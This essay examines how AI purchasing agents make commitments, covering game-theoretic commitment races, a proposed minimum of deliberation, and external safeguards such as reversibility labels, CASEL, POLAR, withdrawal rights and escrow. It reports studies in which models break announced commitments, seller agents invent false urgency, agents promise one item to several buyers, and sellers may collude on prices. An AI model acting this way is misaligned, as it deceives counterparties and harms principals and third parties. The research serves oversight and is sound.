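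This argument comes from game theory and doesn't show how much speed earns in real markets or timed negotiations. The delivery game does suggest that such competition could leave everyone worse off. Suppose users switch to whichever type of assistant has been getting better results, and assistants meet at random without seeing each other's choices. Assistants that hold firm do better as long as they make up less than half of the total, so their share rises to half. Both types then earn an average of 2, less than the 3 everyone would have earned if all of them had yielded. Early adopters of firm assistants gain at other people's expense at first, but they eventually get the lower average too.

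Hughes and colleagues do not regard commitment as bad in itself. The same ability to commit would let two assistants bind themselves to Wednesday, or let companies and governments reach agreements that now fail for lack of trust.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Many people who hear about commitment races reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see the trap. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes this case for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that such agents are under no real time pressure, because they can take as long as they like to choose a commitment and refuse to look at the other side's until they have finished.

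The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if two blind commitments clash. Two agents are dividing a pie, and each demands 51%. Each has committed to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If $x$ is the share that each ends up with, then

$$x = 49 - \tfrac{1}{2}(51 - x), \qquad x = 47.$$

If their demands overlap slightly, each side therefore gets 3 points less than it would from an even split, instead of losing the whole pie. This requires something divisible and a good guess at the other side's demand.

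A few days later, a note on the post described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could do better by adding an exception to its policy, under which it gives in to any counterpart that became stubborn without foreseeing the exception. Fighting such a counterpart does the agent a lot of harm, and giving in does not encourage others like it, since they did not foresee the exception either. But if agents reason this way, crude stubbornness works again. The post's method for keeping small clashes small still holds.

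Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit applies from the beginning, so an agent may bind itself while it is still ignorant, before its later intelligence can help. Intelligence may also fail to solve the problem because the counterpart has it too. A stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a person, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. That seems about right for superintelligence. However, the claim that there is no time pressure doesn't apply to a purchasing agent whose supplier gives it 30 seconds to decide.

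### Policies that respond to the other side's policy

A more technical reply is that an agent should commit to a rule whose outcome depends on the other side's rule. The hotel's agent could run a program that accepts Wednesday if the supplier's program is identical to its own and otherwise holds firm. A supplier that copies the program gets 3. With any other program, it gets 1 if it yields and 0 if it holds firm, so copying is its best choice and it gains nothing by rushing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives a well-known program of this kind for another game, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

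The scheme is fragile. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that early versions require the programs to match exactly, so two programs with the same intentions but different wording would deadlock. Conditional commitments may also require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says may be impractical. For example, a hotel group has reason to keep its agent's instructions private if they include its highest price.

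In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each can verify the other's demand only after a delay. Either could have promised to back down if it found that the other had made a conflicting commitment. But a counterpart that knows an agent will back down when challenged has good reason to challenge it, so each may prefer a demand that it can't withdraw.

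DiGiovanni favours making deadlock less damaging. In the delivery game, the two sides could agree in advance to sign a small trial order, worth 0.5 to each, if both hold firm. This fallback could encourage harder bargaining, because it makes holding firm the better choice whenever $q$ is below two-thirds, instead of only below a half. DiGiovanni would therefore require agents to make the same demands as they would have made without the fallback. How to guarantee this is still an open research question.

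Some decision theorists want agents to be "updateless". An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best given its starting beliefs and follows it, even if it later learns something that makes a different action look better. If a supplier has committed to Friday, an ordinary agent yields because 1 is better than 0. An updateless agent may refuse to yield because a reputation for defying early commitments would have deterred the supplier from making one.

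Whether defiance is the best policy depends on which suppliers the hotel agent faces. Suppose a share $s$ of suppliers are stubborn and will commit to Friday whatever happens, while the rest correctly predict the agent's policy and commit only if doing so benefits them. An agent that always adapts gets 1 from every supplier. An agent that defies early commitments gets 0 from the stubborn suppliers and 3 from the others, who settle for Wednesday. Defiance is better when $3(1-s) > 1$, which means fewer than two-thirds of suppliers are stubborn.

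An agent that starts out believing that 20% of suppliers are stubborn will choose defiance and expect 2.4 per deal. If the true figure is 90%, it will get 0.3 per deal, when adapting would have earned 1. The main objection to fixing a policy early is that the policy is only as good as what the agent knew at the time. Defenders reply that an updateless agent can still learn, because its policy can include an instruction such as "estimate $s$ from the first hundred deals, then decide". But suppliers that know about this instruction can act stubborn for a hundred deals. The agent must use the same early beliefs to decide in advance which evidence to act on. Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless, and writes that he is now glad he could not bind himself to it.

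### Refusing to reward bullies

An agent could also keep track of how a demand came about and refuse to reward any commitment made to exploit it. Such an agent falls outside Kokotajlo's definition of a consequentialist because it cares about history. It doesn't have to refuse every time. If the supplier has committed to Friday, the hotel's agent can yield with a probability slightly below three-quarters. The supplier then averages just under $0.75 \times 4 = 3$, which is no more than it would have earned from Wednesday. This deterrent lowers the hotel's agent's average payoff from 1 to about 0.75 whenever it meets a supplier that has already committed.

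Partial refusal works well if both sides agree on what is fair. In the computing example, agent B thinks A's fair share is $5 million, so it treats the demand for $6.67 million as an attempt to exploit it and accepts no more than three-quarters of the time. Otherwise there is no deal, even though A asked for what it believed was fair. The policy also can't deter a counterpart that committed before learning of it, so an agent that wants to deter others has to announce its policy early, which is another form of the race. Partial refusal still seems the most useful of these replies for commercial agents, because they can survive a failed sale and standards of fair dealing are widely shared.

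### What today's agents can commit to

The case for committing early depends on commitments that are credible, hard to revoke, and seen by the counterpart in time. Current agents rarely make commitments that meet all three conditions.

Announcements alone have little credibility. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, into six one-round games. Each model was told its own publicly announced action and those of the other players, and then chose privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and in games with only two options they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by doing so. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements and attached no penalty to breaking them, so the 56.6% figure may overstate how readily a model would break its own promise, though they suspect that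 models would break those promises too.

A counterpart can't just learn which models to trust, either, because how often a model breaks its commitments can depend on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports repeated games in which a Llama model broke its commitments 98.4% of the time when splitting a restaurant bill and 10.1% of the time when sharing a resource. A Claude model broke its commitments 26.7% of the time in the restaurant game and 61.9% of the time in a game where someone has to volunteer.

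Stronger devices exist outside the model, but each has gaps. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that contracts are incomplete and expensive to enforce, that reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient parties, and that someone can change a program after the other side has inspected it. For the acts open to a purchasing agent, the position is roughly this:

| Act | Credible? | Seen in time? | Hard to revoke? |
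|---|---|---|---|
| Message saying "Monday or no deal" | Weakly | Usually | No |
| Rule or spending limit in the harness | Only if the counterpart can check it | Rarely | No, the operator can change it |
| Accepting an offer | Yes, where the law binds the principal | Yes | Usually |
| Paying a non-refundable deposit | Yes | Yes, once the payment shows | Yes |

An AI agent's most binding commitments are purchases and bookings. Speed helps when something is scarce, such as the last table at a restaurant, but OpenAI's and Meta's personal agents still need a person's approval to pay, so they can't secure scarce items on their own. Threats and final demands, which are the commitments at issue in the game of Chicken, still mostly don't bind the agent.

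Much simpler software can come closer to making an irreversible commitment. A supplier's system that quotes $92, allows 30 seconds to accept and cannot negotiate has committed to its offer without any reasoning. A hotel agent that reasons carefully about the offer has to adapt to it. The agent can find out whether the deadline is real only by letting an offer lapse and seeing whether another follows.

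## The case for a fixed minimum of deliberation

An agent with 30 seconds to accept an offer has to decide how long to think as well as whether to buy. Researchers had a theory of how long to think decades before language models existed. A fixed minimum of deliberation would be pointless for an agent that could follow this theory perfectly, so the case for a minimum rests on the ways real agents fall short of the theory.

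### What another thought is worth

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a game-playing program's search as a decision, like a move on the board. Each step uses time, so it is worth taking only if it might lead to a better move. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same theory to language models. It gives the example of a driver who swerves around an obstacle without deliberating but should choose a retirement investment slowly.

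Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968 and state it formally. Suppose each step of thinking costs $k$, and the agent takes $N$ steps and then picks the action that looks best. If $\mu_i$ is the expected worth of action $i$ by that point, the agent should think in whatever way maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i - kN\right].$$

Such an agent stops thinking once it expects that any further thinking would lose more value than it adds. Hay and colleagues prove that, on average, the value it loses by thinking is never more than the value it would have gained from perfect information.

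With a binding commitment there is also a risk that the counterpart leaves. For a single block of extra thinking, a simplified form of the rule is to go on when

$$\Delta p \times L > c + qS.$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much the extra thinking lowers the chance of a bad commitment, and $L$ is the loss from a bad commitment that the agent can't undo. On the other side, $c$ is the cost of the tokens, $q$ is the chance that the counterpart leaves while the agent thinks, and $S$ is the surplus (the deal's benefit to the principal) lost if it does. The figures in these two cases are invented, except the six cents for 3,000 tokens, which comes from the price assumed earlier.

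| | $50,000 contract | $40 purchase, returnable for $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of a mistake ($\Delta p$) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss from a mistake ($L$) | $50,000 | $5 |
| **Benefit of thinking** | **$1,000** | **$0.10** |
| Tokens ($c$) | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Risk of losing the deal ($qS$) | 0.05 × $5,000 = $250 | 0.05 × $4 = $0.20 |
| **Cost of thinking** | **about $250** | **$0.26** |

The agent should think harder about the contract but make the small purchase without extra deliberation, because the right to return the goods cuts the loss from $40 to $5. The cost of tokens hardly matters for the contract. Thinking harder about the contract might not be worthwhile if the loss were below about $12,500 or the chance that the counterpart leaves were above about 20%.

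### Why the rule alone doesn't justify a floor

An agent that applied this rule perfectly would not need a fixed minimum. It would already think long enough about the contract, and a minimum would change its behaviour only by making it think longer than was worthwhile. Anyone who wants a minimum therefore has to show that agents misapply the rule and tend to think too little.

One well-understood error of this kind comes from the easiest way to apply the rule, which is to ask whether the next step of thinking would be worthwhile on its own. Suppose the hotel group's agent could look up the grade of foam in the chairs and then the fire standard for that foam. Neither fact alone would change its decision, but the two together would. An agent that values one step at a time gives the first step no value and never starts. Hay and colleagues write that such an agent tends to stop too early, and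 they prove that whenever it does choose to think, a perfect agent would think too. Its only mistake about when to stop is therefore stopping too early, which is the kind of mistake a minimum would correct. Russell and Wefald had already called the one-step assumption "untenable in general".

Looking further ahead is the obvious remedy, but *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports that in its experiments this piled one approximation on another and performed poorly. (Language models don't explicitly calculate the value of each step, and they often overthink easy problems, so the proof describes a tendency to watch for rather than how they behave.)

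Deciding how long to think also takes thought. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this "Hamlet's problem". Stopping at the best moment requires reasoning about the reasoning, then reasoning about that, and so on. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, say that the question of how to think is often harder than the decision itself. They conclude that designers should look for the program that does best across all the situations it will face, instead of the best deliberation for each decision. They compare this with the shift in moral philosophy from judging single acts to judging general rules. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) predicts that, in many settings, a good reasoner that perfectly manages its own thinking will do worse than one that doesn't try to, because managing the thinking takes more effort than it saves.

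This is a good argument for setting a rule in advance, but it doesn't show that the rule should be a minimum, since a fixed maximum would end the regress equally well. The choice between them depends on whether agents deliberate too little or too much when the stakes are high.

### What an agent can't see before it has thought

To apply the rule, the agent must estimate $L$ before it has done the thinking. At first glance, buying the wrong chairs might look like a $5,000 mistake, the price of sending them back. The benefit of more thought is then $100, which is less than $250, so the agent stops. But the loss could be $50,000 if the chairs fail the fire standard and the group has to close rooms, and the agent would have discovered this only through the thinking it skipped.

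*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains why a quick estimate of an irreversible act's consequences is likely to be too low. An early step that the agent can't take back limits every later correction, so its consequences include everything that follows from it. After ordering the chairs, the hotel group may sell its old ones and book fitters. Agents also usually go ahead without recording what they didn't know or giving a person a chance to step in. The paper proposes a structured pause whenever the agent lacks a required fact, can't confirm the state of things or has no clear approval for a commitment. It recommends that the operator's policy define which actions are high-impact, because a model can misjudge this or be talked into treating a risky action as routine. Requiring these particular checks seems more useful than requiring a minimum amount of thinking.

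### Urgency that the other side controls

The agent's estimate of $q$ comes largely from the counterpart. In the contract case, the rule favours signing at once if the supplier convinces the agent that the chance of losing the deal is above 20%. Seller agents can arrive at this tactic without a human teaching them. In *EvoEmo* (2025), those optimised for profit came to warn buyers that the price would rise unless they committed within five rounds, or to offer a good price only to those who decided immediately.

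Whether false urgency works on agents is less clear. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built shopping and booking sites with manipulative designs, including countdown timers and claims of limited stock. The urgency designs steered six agents to the site's preferred outcome in 50% to 87.5% of attempts, compared with 22.7% for people. On versions without manipulation, the agents never reached that outcome.

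Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, found that false urgency had almost no effect on AI negotiators. Seventeen open-weight models negotiated for a simulated principal, sometimes against a counterpart that made "exploding" offers but kept improving them. The models' rate of faithful success did not change under this pressure, and breaches of duty rose by a statistically insignificant 1 percentage point. The test provides limited evidence about deliberation because Liu ran the models with thinking off or at low effort, so they had little thinking for a deadline to cut short. An agent hurried into a poor price also still counted as faithful if the price was within the principal's limit. That limit may itself have protected the agents, because the principal had set it as a specific number beforehand.

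A minimum deliberation time makes false urgency less profitable. If a supplier knows that the agent will take 40 seconds over any contract of this size, setting a 30-second deadline only loses the sale. As with throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, this works only if the supplier knows about the minimum and believes that the agent can't lower it. If the agent could waive the minimum for a good enough reason, suppliers would be tempted to invent such reasons.

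### Losses that never reach the reward

Training could in principle teach an agent when to slow down, but rewards that score every failure 0 give it little to learn from. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders for web agents give the same score of 0 to an agent that declines to act and one that leaks the user's credit card. In one widely used database test, an agent that guesses the right record gets the same score as one that checked.

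The problem is worse when losses are rare. Suppose that hasty buying leads to a $50,000 loss once in 1,000 deals, or $50 a deal on average. A training run with 500 purchases has a 61% chance of containing no such loss, while all 500 show the benefit of being brief. The imbalance continues after release, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, because the harm from a hasty act is hard to trace to its cause. An operator who adjusts the effort setting by watching a dashboard will therefore tend to lower it.

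### Harm to people outside the deal

The rule counts only losses to the principal. If bad chairs would cost the hotel group $5,000 and expose its guests to a risk valued at another $20,000, extra thinking with a 2% chance of preventing the purchase is worth $500 in total but only $100 to the group. If that thinking costs $250, the group's agent stops too soon, even if all its estimates are right.

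Experiments suggest that pressure can harm outsiders in this way. *BazaarBench* (2026) had agents trade second-hand goods, then added deadlines and sales targets to their instructions. The number of deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and all five models tried more often to promise one item to several buyers, although they weren't instructed to break the rules. Because the deadlines and targets were added together, the experiment can't separate their effects. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers under urgent pressure from their principals charged significantly higher prices, even when an overseer was present. The sellers may have been colluding, or each may have been reluctant to lower its price, but buyers paid more in either case.

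These harms to third parties are the best reason to prevent operators, as well as agents, from lowering the minimum. An operator has good reason to protect its own customers from bad contracts, but much less reason to pay for deliberation that benefits strangers.

### Problems that agents have rarely met

A generally capable agent may still bargain badly with other agents. DiGiovanni argues that commitment problems are subtle, and that AI systems may face high-stakes bargaining before they are good at it. An agent that has never reflected on these problems could, like the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example, bind itself to its own idea of fairness without considering that its counterpart may have a different one. DiGiovanni has far more powerful systems in mind, but the argument seems to apply at least as well to a purchasing agent trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

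Reflection can prevent that kind of oversight, but DiGiovanni acknowledges that it doesn't remove the incentive to make a hard demand. A fixed minimum of deliberation should therefore reduce careless commitments but do little about the calculated ones that drive commitment races.

### A rule that will sometimes be wrong

The main objection is that a fixed floor will be too high for some commitments and too low for others. A floor of 4,000 tokens would waste 40 seconds on a renewal that the group has signed every year without trouble, and be far too little for a contract with a damaging clause on page 60. An agent trained to be brief might also treat the minimum as the amount required.

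All of this is true, but the alternative to a floor is the agent's own judgement, which also errs both ways. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on simulated personnel and server tasks. When the instructions were to proceed efficiently and not delay, the models held back in only 51% to 80% of the hazardous cases. With mild advice to be careful, GPT-4o went from carrying out 19 of 24 properly authorised tasks to carrying out just one. Fixed checks before each action blocked 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous cases, and the models completed 18 to 22 of the 24 authorised tasks. The fixed rule was wrong fairly often, but much less erratically. (Part of the improvement may come from an added instruction not to ask for approval twice.)

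A floor can also be worthwhile even if it is usually unnecessary. Suppose the extra thinking it forces always costs $250 per contract and is worth either $1,000 or nothing. The floor pays for itself if the thinking is worth $1,000 on more than a quarter of the contracts where it makes an agent think longer. This argument doesn't work for the $40 purchase, where the extra thinking always costs more than it is worth.

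The objection is harder to answer when the effects of delay can't be undone. If an agent waits to book the last seat on a flight to a funeral, for example, someone else may take it, and $S$ may be larger than $L$. A fixed minimum needs exceptions for such cases, written in advance, but a dishonest seller could fake the conditions that trigger them.

The calculation also assumes that more thinking makes a bad commitment less likely. Cuvin and colleagues found that manipulative designs as a whole worked better on models that reasoned more. Where that happens, $\Delta p$ is negative, and a fixed minimum delays the commitment and makes it more likely to be bad.

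## The case for safeguards outside the agent's reasoning

If more thinking can make a commitment worse, thinking may be the wrong thing to regulate. On the fourth view, the principal's ability to undo an action, delay it or approve it first is what matters, and the harness can check this without reading the agent's reasoning. For example, the harness receives an order for 400 chairs as a request with a supplier, a quantity and a price, and it can hold that request however long the agent thought.

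In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to training drivers, and outside safeguards to traffic lights and roundabouts. They think agents need both training and outside safeguards.

### Which actions can an agent undo?

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by reversibility. A second look at the evidence is always possible, but the class determines which other checks are available.

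| Class | Example from the hotel group | Further checks available |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looking up the chair specification | None needed |
| Reversible | Editing a draft order | Trial run in a copy of the system |
| Compensable | Buying chairs that the group can return at its own expense | Human approval; trial run if the supplier's system offers one |
| Irreversible | Paying a non-refundable deposit | Human approval |

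*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes of reversibility and counts a change as fully reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A chair order fails the last two conditions almost at once, because the supplier must agree to cancel and the supplier may already have started packing.

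Somebody has to assign each tool to one of these classes. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". The standard warns against relying on hints from an untrusted source, and a supplier that runs its own ordering tool is one example. Waghmare and Sufi therefore drafted a separate registry of 536 tools, with AI assistance. An operator can override a label but has to record a reason, and any tool not in the registry goes into the most restrictive class.

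The hints and the registry disagreed on 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare. For 20 tools, an operator relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry required. The registry's labels aren't reliable either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, he agreed with 75, chose a stricter class for 67 and a looser one for six. Many of the differences came from unsettled questions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed the change, so better record-keeping alone wouldn't remove them.

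### How CASEL decides when an agent may act

CASEL is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action, it estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that the action is wrong and the consequence $\hat{c}$ if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates $\hat{p}$ by adjusting a raw error score to match how often past actions with that score were wrong. The estimate $\hat{c}$ starts from a fixed severity for the tool, based on facts such as whether the tool moves money, and rises with the amount at stake.

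CASEL then works through these steps:

1. If the principal's intention is unclear, the agent asks.
2. If the evidence is out of date, the agent looks again.
3. The reversibility class determines which checks are possible.
4. If $\hat{p}\hat{c}$ is above a threshold, the agent may not act at once.
5. CASEL picks the remaining option with the lowest total of expected harm and cost:

$$\gamma\,\hat{p}\,\hat{c} + \lambda k + \mu q.$$

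Here $\gamma$ is the share of errors that survive the check, $k$ is the computation it requires and $q$ is the burden on people. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are nominally 0.02 and 0.015. Suppose a search and a non-refundable chair order each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with consequences scored at 0.05 and 0.8. Their risk scores are 0.01 and 0.16.

| Option | Errors that survive ($\gamma$) | Cost of the check | Total for the search | Total for the order |
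|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 100% | 0 | **0.010** | 0.160 |
| Verify | 42% | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.087 |
| Ask a person | 4% | 0.054 | not available | **0.060** |

The search goes ahead and the order goes to a person. A safeguard that looked only at the agent's confidence would treat them alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation of 6,000 tasks with 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. With no safeguard, 32.8% of tasks included at least one seriously harmful error. A system that had the same checks and computing budget but ranked actions only by their chance of error reduced that to 14.8%. CASEL reduced it to 7.0%, though it completed slightly fewer tasks without any error (47.0% against 48.8%). When they limited CASEL to verification, so it could not match the check to the reversibility class, the rate rose to 15.5%.

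The elaborate cost formula contributed less. A simpler system that ranked actions by $\hat{p}\hat{c}$ and gave the riskiest ones the strongest available check had a slightly lower rate of serious harm than CASEL, at 5.8%. But it sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL, so the formula mainly saves human attention.

The threshold in step 4 did not affect those results, because Zhang and colleagues had switched it off. They tested separately whether it could guarantee that average harm from unchecked actions stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee held, but it was very conservative. The lowest limit they could certify was about 0.014, when actual harm was 0.0035. That test used 40,000 past actions, and few companies have that many contracts with known outcomes.

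A larger weakness is that Zhang and colleagues assumed a success rate for each check. The 4% in the table reflects an assumption that a person catches 96% of the errors they see. When every check was half as effective as assumed, serious harm under CASEL rose to 21.0% of tasks. The simulation is good evidence that consequences should determine where scrutiny goes, but it can't show how much harm CASEL would prevent in practice.

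An operator could also train a controller to make these choices. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every available type of action at each: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. A small model trained on the results raised one agent's overall score by up to 0.0575. But forcing an agent to ask a question first did not obviously make it safer. Unauthorised irreversible actions followed in 4.3% of those cases, compared with 3.7% when the agent had to commit immediately. The comparison is rough because an irreversible action was available at only about a fifth of the decision points. The agent could take any action after the forced question, so a single pause early in a task does not replace a check on the commitment itself.

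### POLAR's search for a way back

Before an agent changes anything, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the agent could undo the change if it turned out to be wrong. It works backwards through the proposed tool calls and looks for a sequence that would undo them, using the current state of the database and hand-written labels that record which calls reverse or compensate for which others.

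Each step in that sequence gets a score. An exact undo scores 1, an undo that depends on a condition scores 0.99 if the condition holds, and compensation at a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores 0.81 or 0.855. A step with no undo or compensation scores 0. The sequence gets the lowest step score, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, five of the six models scored lower, with gpt-oss-120B falling from 0.455 to 0.213.

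In the shop, the gpt-oss-120B calls that POLAR blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because their labels recorded effects outside the system. A return lets a customer undo a purchase, so POLAR was blocking the remedy. Unlike CASEL, POLAR also does not include the chance of error in its score, so a return that the customer requested and the agent handled correctly scores 0, the same as a mistaken one.

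The search may have contributed little even to the airline gains. The airline labels contained no exact undo operations, so a version of POLAR that required them should have blocked almost every change. That version improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak agents may make so many wrong changes that blocking most changes improves the score. Kang and colleagues also had no independent record of which blocked actions would have been harmful.

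### Withdrawal rights and cooling-off periods

Some buyers have long had time to think after they commit to a purchase. Under Article 9 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2022), a consumer who buys at a distance can withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery. The trader must refund the price and standard delivery, but the consumer usually pays to return the goods.

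This right makes a short deadline matter much less. Suppose a shopping agent has 30 seconds to accept an offer on a $40 lamp. It can accept, check the reviews over the following days and send the lamp back if they are bad. The agent does its thinking after the commitment, and the most it can lose by rushing is the return postage. Since 19 June 2026, the website or app that took the order must also make it easy to withdraw, according to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026). An agent could abuse the right by ordering five lamps to compare them and returning four, at the sellers' inconvenience.

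The exceptions to the 14-day right of withdrawal matter for agents because they cover much of travel, one of the first tasks companies have offered personal agents for. Article 16 excludes hotel rooms, car rental, catering and leisure services booked for a specific date, as well as goods made to order, goods that spoil quickly and contracts concluded at public auctions. Article 3 excludes passenger transport, so a user whose agent books the wrong flight can't withdraw under this law. The hotel group can't either, because it buys its chairs as a business.

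The United States has a narrower rule, written for high-pressure selling. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, lets buyers cancel certain sales until midnight of the third business day if the sale was made at their home or workplace, or at a seller's temporary location such as a hotel room. A buyer who signs on a Monday normally has until Thursday night. The rule doesn't cover sales made entirely online, which excludes nearly everything an AI agent buys.

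Both rules apply after the deal. A market can also add a delay before it, for example by collecting offers into batches so that a reply sent a few seconds later counts the same as an earlier one.

### When an agent's mistake binds its principal

By default, American law allows software to bind people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 applies in every state except New York, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains. Ohio's version of section 14, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms.

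Section 10(2) lets people cancel some contracts they made by mistake. Suppose a shopper types 40 chairs instead of 4 into a shop's automated system, which gives no chance to correct the order. The shopper can escape the contract by promptly reporting the mistake, returning the chairs and taking no benefit from them. If the shop had shown a confirmation screen, this right would not apply.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) treats the section as a reason for companies that provide AI agents to let customers review transactions before they become final. That is good advice, but the section protects principals less than it might appear to, because the Act's official comment limits it to errors made by a human being. If the shopper's own agent ordered 40 chairs by mistake, the general law of mistake would apply instead, which is much less predictable.

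A chance to review can even count against a principal. Stanford Law School points out that customers arguably adopt a transaction if they could have corrected an error in it but didn't. This doctrine, ratification, might also bind a company to a contract its agent negotiated outside the limits the company intended, according to an American Arbitration Association paper reported by Forkast. A hotel group that leaves its agent's orders unread in a review queue could therefore be worse off than one with no queue.

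Recent guidance mostly places responsibility on whoever uses the agent. In Britain, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are responsible if an agent they use breaks the law. In April 2025, the European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, adopted 25 model articles on AI assistants for consumer contracts. According to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), they include detailed design requirements and rules on liability. The articles are non-binding proposals for legislators.

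### Escrow and other devices for agents

Where the law gives no right to withdraw, the parties can write one into the deal. The hotel group could place its $36,800 in escrow, where a third party holds the money until an inspector confirms that the chairs meet the fire standard. If the chairs fail, the group gets its money back and loses only some time and a fee, even if its agent accepted in haste.

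Chan and colleagues propose giving agents access to escrow and several similar commitment devices. One is the assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if enough others join, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter. This could settle the earlier dispute over delivery dates, because each agent could sign for Wednesday knowing that its signature counted only if the other also signed. Another is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions hold. The program can't inspect a chair, so it would need a reliable digital report from someone who has.

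These devices need the counterpart's consent, and a supplier with unsuitable chairs has a strong incentive to refuse, though its refusal would be informative. But an operator can review its agent's actions and reverse some of them even if nobody else adopts the same tools.

Commitment devices can also make actions harder to reverse, since they are meant to make promises hard to break. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent that misunderstands its user could lock the user's money into a project the user doesn't support.

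### When approval becomes routine

OpenAI's and Meta's personal agents need approval for each purchase, which is a strong safeguard for someone who buys a few things a week.

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of requests rises. Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore warnings that are too frequent or hard to follow, much as internet users skip the terms of service, and to trust automated systems without checking them. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack and counted 1,904 points at which the agent would have had to ask for approval, or about 1.6 per run. If a business that handles 100,000 offers a day sent 8.7% of them to a person, as CASEL did in the simulation, and each took 30 seconds, approvals would take more than 72 hours of work every day.

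An operator can estimate how careful those people need to be. In the earlier example of the non-refundable chair order, asking a person is better than automatic verification only if the person catches at least 79% of the errors. Someone deciding every 30 seconds against a supplier's deadline may well catch fewer. The most likely remedy is to send fewer requests, so CASEL's reduction in approvals may justify its slightly higher rate of harm.

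### Commitments made in words

External safeguards work best for purchases, because a purchase is a separate step with a price attached. But promises, threats and harmless questions all go through the same messaging tool, so a label on that tool applies equally to "When could you deliver?" and "We'll order another 400 in March."

Waghmare and Sufi's strictest class includes any action that deliberately sends content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete it later, because the readers may remember it. That is the right class for a secret, but if an operator applied it throughout a negotiation, a person would have to approve every message. Alternatively, a second model could read each message and flag those that commit the principal. This check is still outside the agent, but it depends on reasoning, so somebody has to decide how much the second model should think.

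In England, people negotiating a sale often mark their letters "subject to contract", so that nothing in them binds until both sides sign. An operator could get partial protection by having the harness add a similar notice to every message its agent sends. A careless promise would then normally have no legal force, although a supplier who had planned for the March order would still feel let down. The notice would also make the agent's threats less credible, which some operators would see as a drawback. It also wouldn't limit the harm from disclosures. If the agent tells the supplier that the group would pay up to $105 a chair, the supplier will bargain with that limit in mind.

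## Does longer thinking lead to better commitments?

The case for a fixed minimum assumes that extra thinking makes a bad commitment less likely. The rule for when to go on thinking used $\Delta p$ for that effect, but all its values so far were invented. Experiments on language models offer some evidence, though mostly on related questions, such as whether a model shares money in a game or refuses a harmful request.

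Many of these experiments compare a reasoning model with a different model that answers at once. The two models usually also differ in training data, size and tuning. Suppose the hotel group moves its purchasing agent to a reasoning model and the agent starts to bargain harder. The cause may be the thinking, or it may be that the new model was trained on thousands of mathematics problems that did not reward generosity.

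Running one model at several effort levels, or with thinking on and off, removes most of these other explanations. It is also the relevant comparison for a floor, which would change how long a given model thinks, not the model itself. But developers train a model to associate each effort level with a style, so "high" may differ from "low" in more than length.

### Games in which reasoning models shared less

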